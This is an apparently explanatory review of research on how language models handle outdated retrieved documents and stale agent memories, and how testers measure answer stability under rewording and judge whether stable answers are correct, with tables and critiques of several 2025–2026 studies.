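A model that refused to trust documents would have a different problem, because what it learned in training can be out of date. In another part of the study, all 12 models did worse on medical reversals from around or after their training than on long-settled ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the long-settled reversals and 87% on the recent ones, while GPT-4o scored 100% and 76%. The recent questions may have been harder, but current documents would still have helped these models.

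### Dates compared with an explicit end of validity

A model could in principle use an old document for questions about the period when it applied and ignore it afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals with a clear end date. They kept the document, the question and the two possible answers the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The result is the applicability gap:

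applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

A model scores 0 if it always follows the document or always ignores it, and 100 points if it switches every time. Two further versions of the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
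|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Qwen-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases when given only dates, and in all 50 when given an explicit end date. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a clear rule about validity but do not reliably infer validity from ordinary dates.

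The second half of that conclusion is a little too harsh. A 2019 document and a 2025 question do not show whether anything changed in between, and a person who had not heard of the change would follow the document too. A model needs prior information about the reversal to switch correctly, so the low scores partly reflect a lack of that information. The small models' scores are clearer evidence of poor reasoning, because these models often failed to switch even when the prompt included the end date.

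A model can also flag a document as possibly outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. Yet when the prompt told it to follow the document, it gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without the document. It also labelled 39 of the 87 up-to-date documents as superseded, so the label was not very informative. Qwen2.5-7B labelled most outdated documents "uncertain" but followed them about as often.

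Filtering documents before the model reads them helps somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, software that reorders search results. It scored each document on similarity to the question and recency, weighted equally, and added a small bonus for wording that explicitly refers to replaced guidance. For each question, the collection held one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, re-ranking cut the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two fields, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. The rates were still between 53% and 61% afterwards.

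### Searching for facts that change quickly

A live search often returns both old and new versions of a fact, along with pages on slightly different questions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%.

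To find out why the remaining answers were wrong, they first checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then ran the model again with only that evidence, and once more with the other pages added. If the model succeeded only without the other pages, those pages had caused the error. This was the most common failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had often found the right page but relied on a wrong one.

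The study also shows that an answer key can quickly go out of date. Some answers marked wrong were correct, and the error was in the benchmark. In 76% of these cases, the true answer had changed since the key was written, and in another 10%, the reference page no longer supported the key.

Hu and colleagues then built fixed sets of documents to see which kinds of page mislead a model. One of their questions was who holds the record for Album of the Year wins. An outdated page gives a tie from before February 2024. A page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as the record holder, but only among artists, which answers a narrower question. The researchers also created two kinds of false page. One repeats the outdated tie under a new date, and the other credits someone with an invented number of wins.

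| Documents given with the correct evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% |
| Outdated pages | 65% | 64% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a different question | 56% | 62% |
| The same plus false pages, web addresses shown | 43% | 43% |
| The same plus false pages, web addresses hidden | 34% | 35% |

Outdated pages did the least damage, probably because a model can avoid them by choosing the newest page. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents in two earlier benchmarks were older than the correct one, so this shortcut would have worked there too. It fails when the newest page answers a different question or has a false date.

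This also explains an apparent conflict with the results from Ahmed and colleagues, in which a single outdated document did great damage. They gave their models only the old version, so the models had nothing newer to compare it with.

### Agents that remember both versions

An AI agent that stores facts between sessions has the same problem. Suppose it stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone asks which team Sagan rides for now, both statements match the question about equally well. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested this with Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

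Similarity also can't easily detect a conflict when the agent stores a new fact that contradicts an old one. Yadav compared 98 pairs of statements and found that contradictions were slightly more similar to the original (0.81 on average) than restatements (0.80). Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters one number, while a paraphrase may alter every word.

Sorting the search results by date seems an obvious solution, and it put the current version first for 92.5% of Murshed's questions. But the older version was usually still in the list that the model received. The table shows how often two models then gave the correct answer:

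| What the memory returned | Current version first | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar statements | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| The same, sorted by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Matched by name, old versions kept | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Matched by name, old versions removed | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

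The last two rows are the best comparison because both methods put the same statement first for every question. Qwen scored 65.6 percentage points lower, and GLM 29.5 points lower, when the old versions were kept further down the list. The two methods would have scored the same on a test of only the first result.

Sorting the statements from newest to oldest made Qwen's answers worse than leaving them unsorted. Reversing that order made them better than the unsorted list did, so Qwen may have taken the last statement as the latest one. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, the problem largely disappeared for both models, because they could compare two versions and choose the newer one. Choosing the newer version is safer in Murshed's data than on the open web, because the newest version in that data is always the current one.

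Removing old versions requires recognising that two statements concern the same fact, which is harder when people use short names. A method that relied on exact names ranked the current version first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time when later statements used "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". Deletion also removes information that someone may need to answer a question about the past. Instead of deleting old facts, Yadav's system, MemStrata, records each fact's start date, any end date and a link to any replacement. It searches only the facts without an end date.

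The software must then use the end dates it has stored. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system already in use, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use the marks and ranked the current fact first for 35% of questions. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83%.

Yadav reports much larger gains for MemStrata. When a small model answered questions about changed software settings and similar facts, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0% to 3% of the time with MemStrata. However, Yadav develops the product, and the tests used one model and 20 to 30 template sentences per task. MemStrata could extract the facts it needed from about 97% of such templates but from only about 44% of messier text.

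An earlier version of Yadav's benchmark marked old facts with the word "[OUTDATED]". Removing the marker lowered the scores of two rival methods by 14 and 18 points but MemStrata's by only 4. The rivals had relied on the marker, which made the benchmark too easy because real outdated facts rarely carry one. In a working system, though, a reliable marker would be very useful, for the same reason that explicit end dates helped Qwen-72B.

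### Missing, wrong and manipulated dates

All of these remedies depend on accurate dates. With no dates, Ahmed and colleagues' re-ranker reduced poisoning by at most 4 points and in one case slightly increased it. With incorrect dates, it never selected the up-to-date document in any of the four fields, which was worse than ignoring dates.

Murshed tested two kinds of error in agent memories. Shuffling the dates cut the accuracy of sorting by date from 92.5% to 48.4%, but didn't affect a method that kept whichever version arrived last. Shuffling the order of arrival cut that method's accuracy from 97.2% to 47.2% and left date sorting unchanged. In a milder and more realistic test, old reports arrived late for a quarter of the facts, and the accuracy of keeping the last arrival fell to 72.9%. When this method kept an old report, it had already deleted the correct version, so the model received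 only the wrong statement.

People can also manipulate dates. A publisher who republishes an old article under a new date gains readers and makes the article more persuasive to a model. Hu and colleagues tested how much models rely on dates by swapping those of the correct and the outdated pages without changing their content, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of the correct and the false pages lowered it by 23.6 points, so the apparent source mattered more than the date.

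*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes an experiment that anyone can use to test a particular system for this preference. A model first ranks 100 passages by relevance to a question. The researchers then add an invented publication date to each passage. The last passage is dated 1 January 2025, and each one above it is dated a year earlier than the one below, so the top passage appears to date from 1926. The model then ranks the passages again. Only the dates have changed, so a model that ranked only by relevance would keep the order, while one that ranked only by date would nearly reverse it.

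Preferring recent text is often reasonable, since newer pages are more likely to reflect the latest change. But a page's date may be wrong, and a checker can test it against the content. A page dated 2026 that describes a 2024 election as upcoming is probably older than its date. If the content gives no such clue and no other source confirms the date, the checker should treat the page's freshness as unknown.

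## How is the stability of an answer measured?

A tester can measure the sensitivity of an answer even when it has no source or date, because the test only requires asking the question in other ways. The tester writes several versions of the question, checks that they mean the same thing, collects an answer to each, groups the answers by meaning and computes a stability score from the sizes of the groups. The score does not show whether stable answers are more often correct.

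A tester who rewords a question can easily change its meaning by accident. Suppose the original question is whether US courts must accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. "If a statute is unclear, does a US court have to adopt the agency's reading as long as it is reasonable?" is the same question. "Should US courts accept an agency's reasonable reading?" is a different one, because it is about what the rule ought to be. A model can answer no to the original and yes to this one without contradicting itself, so counting the difference as instability would be the tester's mistake.

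### Kinds of perturbation

Most tests draw on a few families of perturbation:

| Family | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Wording | Synonyms, sentence structure or tone |
| Typing errors | Misspellings, stray spaces, words run together |
| Format | Layout and separators, or quotation marks and blank lines around the question |
| Option labels | 1, 2, 3 instead of A, B, C |
| Option order | The same options, reversed or rotated |
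| Irrelevant context | Added sentences that have no bearing on the answer |

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with all of these except irrelevant context. For each question they recorded the share of versions that gave the most common answer. The average share was 0.94 when they swapped single words for synonyms, 0.93 with spelling mistakes, 0.91 when they reworded the instruction, 0.81 when they changed the format, 0.80 when they changed the option labels and 0.41 when they changed the option order. Answers to questions about opinions and values were less stable than answers to factual questions (0.79 against 0.85 over all the changes). Results should be reported separately for each type of change, because a single average would hide these differences and the instability probably has different causes.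 For example, a model that changes its answer when the options move may favour a position in the list.

However, the figure for option order, 0.485 on factual questions, may be too low. The most common answer appears at least as often as the correct one, so this figure would mean the models got at most 48.5% of the reordered questions right, which is surprisingly poor for well-known multiple-choice sets such as MMLU and ARC. When a tester moves an option from A to C, the software has to translate the letter back before it compares answers. Otherwise, a model that picked the same option every time would look unstable. The paper describes this step for substituted labels but is less clear about reordered options.

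Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer because the model processes equivalent prompts differently. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the lists of numbers that small open models compute at each layer for two prompts with the same meaning. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the two lists were almost identical at first and grew steadily further apart in later layers. In an image classifier, the lists for pictures of the same kind of object instead grew closer together through much of the network. Forcing the two prompts' numbers to match at one layer made the language model's outputs more alike, but almost any model would be expected to show this effect.

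### Checking that the meaning survives

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions and then filtered the results. Software discarded versions as too similar if they shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two followed logically from each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the software on 92% to 98%, depending on the set of questions.

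Even 92% agreement could leave many problems with a faulty rewording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the annotators disagreed with the software about 7.6% of pairs, and each problem had 8.4 rewordings on average. If 7.6% of the rewordings changed the problem, and the errors fell at random, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty version. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. All 13 models, from a Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, scored 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower on average across the versions than on the original wording. One would expect strong models to lose much less than weak ones, unless some of the problems had changed.

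Faghih and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter filter, which kept a rewording only if GPT-5 also accepted it. They conclude that the pattern stayed the same, and for weak models it did. The share of problems on which Llama-3 8B's original answer differed from its majority answer went from 13.7% to 13.1%. But the share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Bad rewordings may therefore account for a larger part of the measured instability in more stable models.

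A judge can also be too lenient. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a perturbation if it preserves the correct answer and all necessary information. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typing errors, deleted minor words, or words wrongly split or merged. It rejected five, some for changes to phrases such as "greater than". Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 accepted almost everything, most of the other 6% were probably questions that it accepted but the annotators considered damaged.

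Some checks on altered questions can be done without a judge. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, generated 5,673 altered versions of 100 mathematics problems and rejected 21% of the versions using automatic checks, including one for whether the numbers needed for the answer were still there. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) criticises an earlier measure of consistency for not verifying that altered versions keep the same meaning.

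The same methods apply to the instructions given to LLM judges. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators compared reworded judging instructions and largely agreed on whether two versions called for the same task (kappa 0.78). The judges' verdicts still showed low consistency across the versions, so a citation score can depend partly on the wording of the judge's instructions.

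### Grouping the answers

Software can easily treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Comparing answers written in words takes more judgment, because "thirty days" and "one month" mean the same thing in casual conversation but may not in a contract dispute.

For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues grouped answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This method requires an answer key and counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would count as perfectly stable. To measure sensitivity without an answer key, a tester has to compare the answers with each other, as Faghih and colleagues did for mathematics.

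Failed outputs need to be counted separately from valid answers. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) found that some models looked consistent only because they repeatedly gave invalid or incomplete output, from which the software extracted an empty answer.

### Computing the score

Suppose ten rewordings of a question produce answer A seven times, B twice and C once. The simplest score is the share of the most common answer, 0.7. The self-consistency score is the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer. If the same version may be drawn twice, this is the sum of the squared shares:

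0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

This figure is slightly flattering, because one draw in ten pairs a version with itself, and a version always agrees with itself. Counting only pairs of distinct versions gives

(7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (10 × 9) = 0.49

The difference matters most when there are few versions. Two versions that disagree score 0.5 by the sum of squares and 0 by distinct pairs. A record should therefore state which formula the tester used. It should also avoid using the term "self-consistency" on its own, because some researchers use it for agreement under resampling.

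Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when all ten answers match and 2.30 when all ten differ. Rare answers affect it more than they affect the self-consistency score. If the three minority answers had all been different, the sum of squares would have fallen only from 0.54 to 0.52, while entropy would have risen from 0.80 to 0.94. Semantic entropy, an older and widely used measure, applies the same formula to groups of answers with the same meaning. It was designed for repeated answers to one unchanged question, but the calculation works equally well for answers to reworded versions of the question.

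Counting the distinct answers is a poor substitute for these scores. *Explain-Query-Test* (2025) uses 1 − (u − 1)/N, where u is the number of distinct answers and N the number of versions. With ten versions, a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both score 0.9, although the answer is far less stable in the second case.

Ten versions are also a small sample. If 26% of all possible rewordings would change the answer, ten drawn at random would still all agree about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). After ten identical answers, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 26% of rewordings would change the answer. Bringing this limit below 5% takes 59 identical answers. In the earlier example, where seven of ten answers were A, the 95% interval for A's true share runs from about 35% to 93%.

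Even these limits depend on the versions being a random sample of the ways people might ask. Versions written by one model probably resemble each other more than real users' questions do, so Faghih and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on instability.

### Separating rewording from chance

When a model samples its answers, two versions of a question can get different answers by chance. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the tester can sample several answers to each version, as *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does.

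Suppose a model answers yes 70% of the time over ten versions of a question. It might answer yes 70% of the time to each version, in which case wording makes no difference. Or it might always answer yes to seven versions and no to three, in which case resampling any one version would suggest perfect stability. A mixture is also possible. If five versions get yes 90% of the time and five get it 50% of the time, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

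0.21 (total) = 0.17 (chance within each version) + 0.04 (differences between versions)

Wording then accounts for about a fifth of the variation. A tester who asked each version only once would typically see about seven yeses and three noes in all three cases.

Many studies avoid the problem by always taking the model's most probable token. Some models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, don't allow this, and the studies' results may not apply to products that sample tokens.

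*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test that keeps the randomness and also works for free text. Software collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes how similar the original prompt's answers are to each other and to the altered prompt's answers. If the alteration has no effect, these two sets of similarities should look alike. The effect size, ω, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, a measure of distance that is 0 for identical distributions.

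The p-value shows how easily chance alone could produce a distance that large. Software pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two halves, recomputes ω and repeats this many times:

p = (1 + random splits with ω at least as large) ÷ (1 + all random splits)

If 12 of 999 random splits reach the observed ω, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, four medical roles gave effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.25, none of them statistically significant. "Comedian" gave 0.32 (p < 0.001) and "NeurIPS reviewer", a reviewer for a machine learning conference, gave 0.28 (p < 0.01). "Child" gave 0.27 and "robot from the future" 0.15, neither significant. An effect size of 0.2 can therefore be due to chance, because two small samples never match exactly. The p-value isn't enough on its own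 either, because with enough answers even a trivial shift becomes significant.

Testing many perturbations also produces false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 here. The result for "comedian" is still significant at this threshold, but the result for "reviewer" may not be.

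A non-significant result doesn't show that an answer is stable, because the test may have used too few answers to detect a change. Embeddings can also miss important changes, as they did with the contradictory statements in Yadav's experiment.

The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. Resampling shows whether rewording matters at all. To find out whether a particular detail matters, the tester needs to compare against rewording, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They also re-examined a study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of language. With rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant,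 about as many as a 5% threshold would produce by chance.

### Changes in probability

An answer can become less certain without changing. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85% after a rewording, the most probable answer is still yes, and a count of changed answers records nothing. Distributional sensitivity does record the shift. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define it as the average distance between the model's probabilities for the original question and its probabilities for each altered version:

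S(x) = average over x′ of D(p(·|x), p(·|x′))

Here x is the original question, x′ is an altered version, p(·|x) gives the probabilities of the possible answers to x, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, for example as half the sum of their absolute differences. If "yes" has a probability of 95% for the original question and 85%, 45% and 95% for three rewordings, the distances are 0.10, 0.50 and 0, and S, their average, is 0.20.

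Yang and colleagues found that such measures detect real effects far more reliably than counts of changed answers do. But they require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. A tester can estimate the probabilities by resampling each version, which takes many more queries.

### Recent measurements

Romanou and colleagues at Meta first published *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October. They altered six sets of multiple-choice questions in several ways and recorded the largest fall in accuracy within each family of changes. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, for five of the eight models:

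| Model | Typing and word errors | Padding with symbols or spaces | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Errors in words lowered every model's performance, including that of the commercial models. But the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, a far higher rate than most users'. Choosing the worst result in each family also exaggerates the falls somewhat, because some results are low by chance. The small effect of rewording may be partly due to GPT-4o, which wrote the rewordings. Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

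The study also reports that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Perturbations accounted for about half of the variation in correctness for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each version ran only once, so the study can't separate the effect of a perturbation from chance.

A change in accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by only 0.1 points when they replaced its original answers with its majority answers. Yet the grade changed on 14% of the questions, and on 30% the versions didn't all receive the same grade. The share of questions with differing grades depends on the number of versions. If each version has an independent 5% chance of deviating,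 at least one will deviate on 19% of questions with four versions and on 34% with eight.

Golsefid's August 2026 study covers seven families of change at up to five levels of severity. Its "stability" score is the share of correct answers, weighted toward versions whose text changed more. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0, so the score measures accuracy under these changes rather than how much the answers vary.

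| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Format | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Extra background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
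| Question made unanswerable | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

The first five kinds of change hardly affected the two strongest models, while GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or extra background. The low scores for conflicting instructions are harder to interpret because some versions included instructions to disregard the task or use the wrong operation, and it isn't obvious that a model should ignore an instruction in the user's own prompt.

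In the last row, the answer should change, because the altered question has no answer and the correct response is to point this out. A model that never changed its answer would pass every other test of sensitivity and fail this one, so a complete test must also include changes that should alter the answer. When a problem had an impossible premise, the three commercial models recognised this only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate a number.

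These four models are old, but sensitivity to wording also appears in newer ones. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used gemini-3.1-flash-lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three rewordings of the instructions, 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the labels for 1,000 tasks stayed the same. On the study's finer scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level, so most of the changes were small.

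### Long answers

A single score is not very informative for a long answer, because some of its claims may be stable and others not. Suppose ten versions of a request for a contract summary each produce a page. Eight summaries give a notice period of 30 days, one gives 60 days and one doesn't mention it. Three state that the contract renews automatically, and the other seven don't mention this. The ten summaries may look very similar overall, even though one contradicts eight others on the notice period.

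The tester should therefore split the original answer into claims, as for a citation check, and count how many of the other answers state, contradict or omit each one. The tester should count omissions separately from contradictions because seven summaries that leave out the renewal clause may only be shorter, whereas a summary that gives 60 days contradicts the others.

An LLM judge usually has to match the claims, and its mistakes accumulate across comparisons. If the judge is wrong in 10% of comparisons, there is a 61% chance that it will falsely report at least one omission or contradiction for a claim that appears in all nine other answers. A tester should therefore look at the share of answers that agree rather than treat one reported conflict as proof of instability.

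When the software retrieves documents, rewording a question may change which ones it fetches. Testers should keep the documents fixed to isolate the model's own sensitivity, or let each version of the question run its own search to learn what users will experience. In the second case, they should also record which documents each search found.

### The cost in queries

Getting five answers to each of ten versions takes 50 queries, plus the calls needed to write the versions, check their meaning and compare the answers. Rauba and colleagues' test uses k answers for the original prompt and for each of m alterations, which takes k(m + 1) queries. With eight alterations and 20 answers per prompt, that is 180 queries. The random splits reuse these answers, so they need no further queries. Testing a research agent takes much more work, because each version repeats all of the agent's searches and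 page requests.

Fewer versions may be enough for some purposes. Hiremath and Hiremath found that four perturbations identified wrong answers about as well as eight did, with scores of 0.741 and 0.742 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are averages over many questions, but four versions still give a very imprecise estimate for any single question.

Discovering that an answer is unstable takes much less testing than confirming that it is stable. If 30% of rewordings would change the answer, five rewordings have an 83% chance of including at least one that does. A tester can therefore begin with a handful of rewordings, stop if the answers clearly disagree, and test dozens more only when the decision requires strong evidence of stability.

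## Is a stable answer more likely to be correct?

A stable answer is usually more likely to be correct than an unstable one, but how much more likely depends on how often the model's wrong answers are also stable. When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answers are guesses and tend to differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did. If every day of the year were an equally likely guess, all three dates would match in about one of every 133,000 sets of three. A fact the model has learned well should come out the same each time, but a model can also learn something false and may repeat that error just as consistently.

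### A comparison of 24 methods

Researchers often use a number called AUROC to describe how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 ways of judging a model's reliability from its outputs alone. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on samples of 500 questions from four datasets. Three datasets have open questions, and the fourth is a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract common misconceptions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models:

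| Method | Open questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence once | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| Model divides 100% among several possible answers, once | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| The same, averaged over five samples | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| Semantic entropy of resampled answers | 76.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement across five wordings (SPUQ) | 77.6% | – |
| Stated confidence combined with agreement across prompts (SteerConf) | 82.6% | 76.5% |
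| Comparison of an explanation for each option (T3) | – | 85.8% |

Each of the eleven methods that compare a model's answers with each other averaged between 75.6% and 78.3% on the open questions, so stability is clearly informative about correctness. Rewording the question worked about as well as resampling it, but so did a single query in which the model weighed several possible answers. The best methods combined this kind of self-assessment with repeated answers.

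Semantic entropy did worse on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, but one would also expect a lower score if the models have learned the misconceptions the questions target.

### A correlation of 0.995

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a post by an engineer on the forum LessWrong, reports a much closer relationship. In its procedure, the user first turns off web search and asks the model an easy question on the topic. If the model refuses to answer, the user should not rely on it for that topic. If it answers, the user turns search back on and asks the real question five times in separate conversations.

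The engineer tried this on eight sports leagues with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. The main question was how many hours of play a league had in one season, excluding overtime. The models answered 320 main questions and 320 screening questions. Stability and accuracy had an R² of 0.995, meaning that a straight-line relationship between them accounts for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. The R² between the models' stated confidence and accuracy was only 0.02.

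The R² of 0.995 comes from 52 points, each the average of five answers. The original 64 points had an R² of 0.94, but the engineer removed the 12 for which the model had refused to answer a screening question. Averaging tends to raise R² because it smooths out differences between individual answers.

A bigger problem is that accuracy and stability come from the same five answers. Accuracy is 1 minus the relative error, averaged over the five, and stability is 1 minus their standard deviation divided by their mean. Suppose the true figure is 1,000 hours, and a model answers 1,000 four times and 1,300 once. Its accuracy is 94% and its stability 87%. If the wrong answer is 1,600 instead, accuracy falls to 88% and stability to 76%. When four answers are right, the two measures fall together almost linearly as the fifth gets further from the true figure, whatever the reason for the error. All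 five answers also share one stability score, so a reader can't use it to tell whether the answer they received is the wrong one.

The engineer developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where its predictions of accuracy were off by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the second half repeated the same questions about the same leagues, so the test is weak evidence that the procedure works on other subjects. The post describes the work as exploratory.

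It also describes stable answers that were wrong. ChatGPT-5-mini consistently overestimated how many games the Finnish women's basketball league had played, a figure it had neither learned nor looked up. The screening question detected this case. The engineer also found that answers became artificially consistent when the models had access to earlier conversations, so anyone repeating a question should turn memory off.

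### Wrong answers that don't change

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) examined an effect they call prompt multiplicity, in which prompts with similar overall accuracy can produce different answers to the same question. They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks with fixed answer options, using 10 to 50 versions of each prompt.

The effect was large on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Across 20 orderings of the options, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Yet most of the models with detailed results in the paper changed their answer to at least half of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was an exception, changing its answer to 31% of them.

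Ganesh and colleagues called an answer consistent if its self-consistency score was at least 0.8. On Med-HALT, a large share of answers were inconsistent. On TruthfulQA, most errors were persistent. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, it kept answering that the mouse would probably ask for a glass of milk, as happens in a children's book.

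The contrast between the two benchmarks may be exaggerated because the researchers perturbed them differently. On Med-HALT, they reordered the answer options, which often affects models' answers, whereas on TruthfulQA they reordered only the six example questions that came before the real one.

They also tested four scores used to detect hallucinations on three of the benchmarks. For each of the 12 combinations, they checked whether the average score differed between correct and incorrect answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. The difference was statistically significant in 6 of the 12 tests for correctness and 11 of the 12 for consistency. They conclude that the scores detect consistency and not correctness. That is a little too strong, since half of the correctness tests did find a significant difference, and comparing averages can miss some of a score's predictive power.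 On TruthfulQA, however, none of the four scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

The models in this study are old, ranging from GPT-J to Llama 3, and those with detailed results got only 28% to 35% of the Med-HALT questions right. With five options per question, random guessing would get 20% right, so much of the instability probably came from guessing. A current model would probably guess less often.

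Persistent errors also appear in somewhat newer models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It resampled wrong answers 15 times and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this pattern continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

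Tan and colleagues also report that semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 82% to 92%, but only 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors. The second result is almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures only variation in meaning, and they selected the self-consistent errors for having none.

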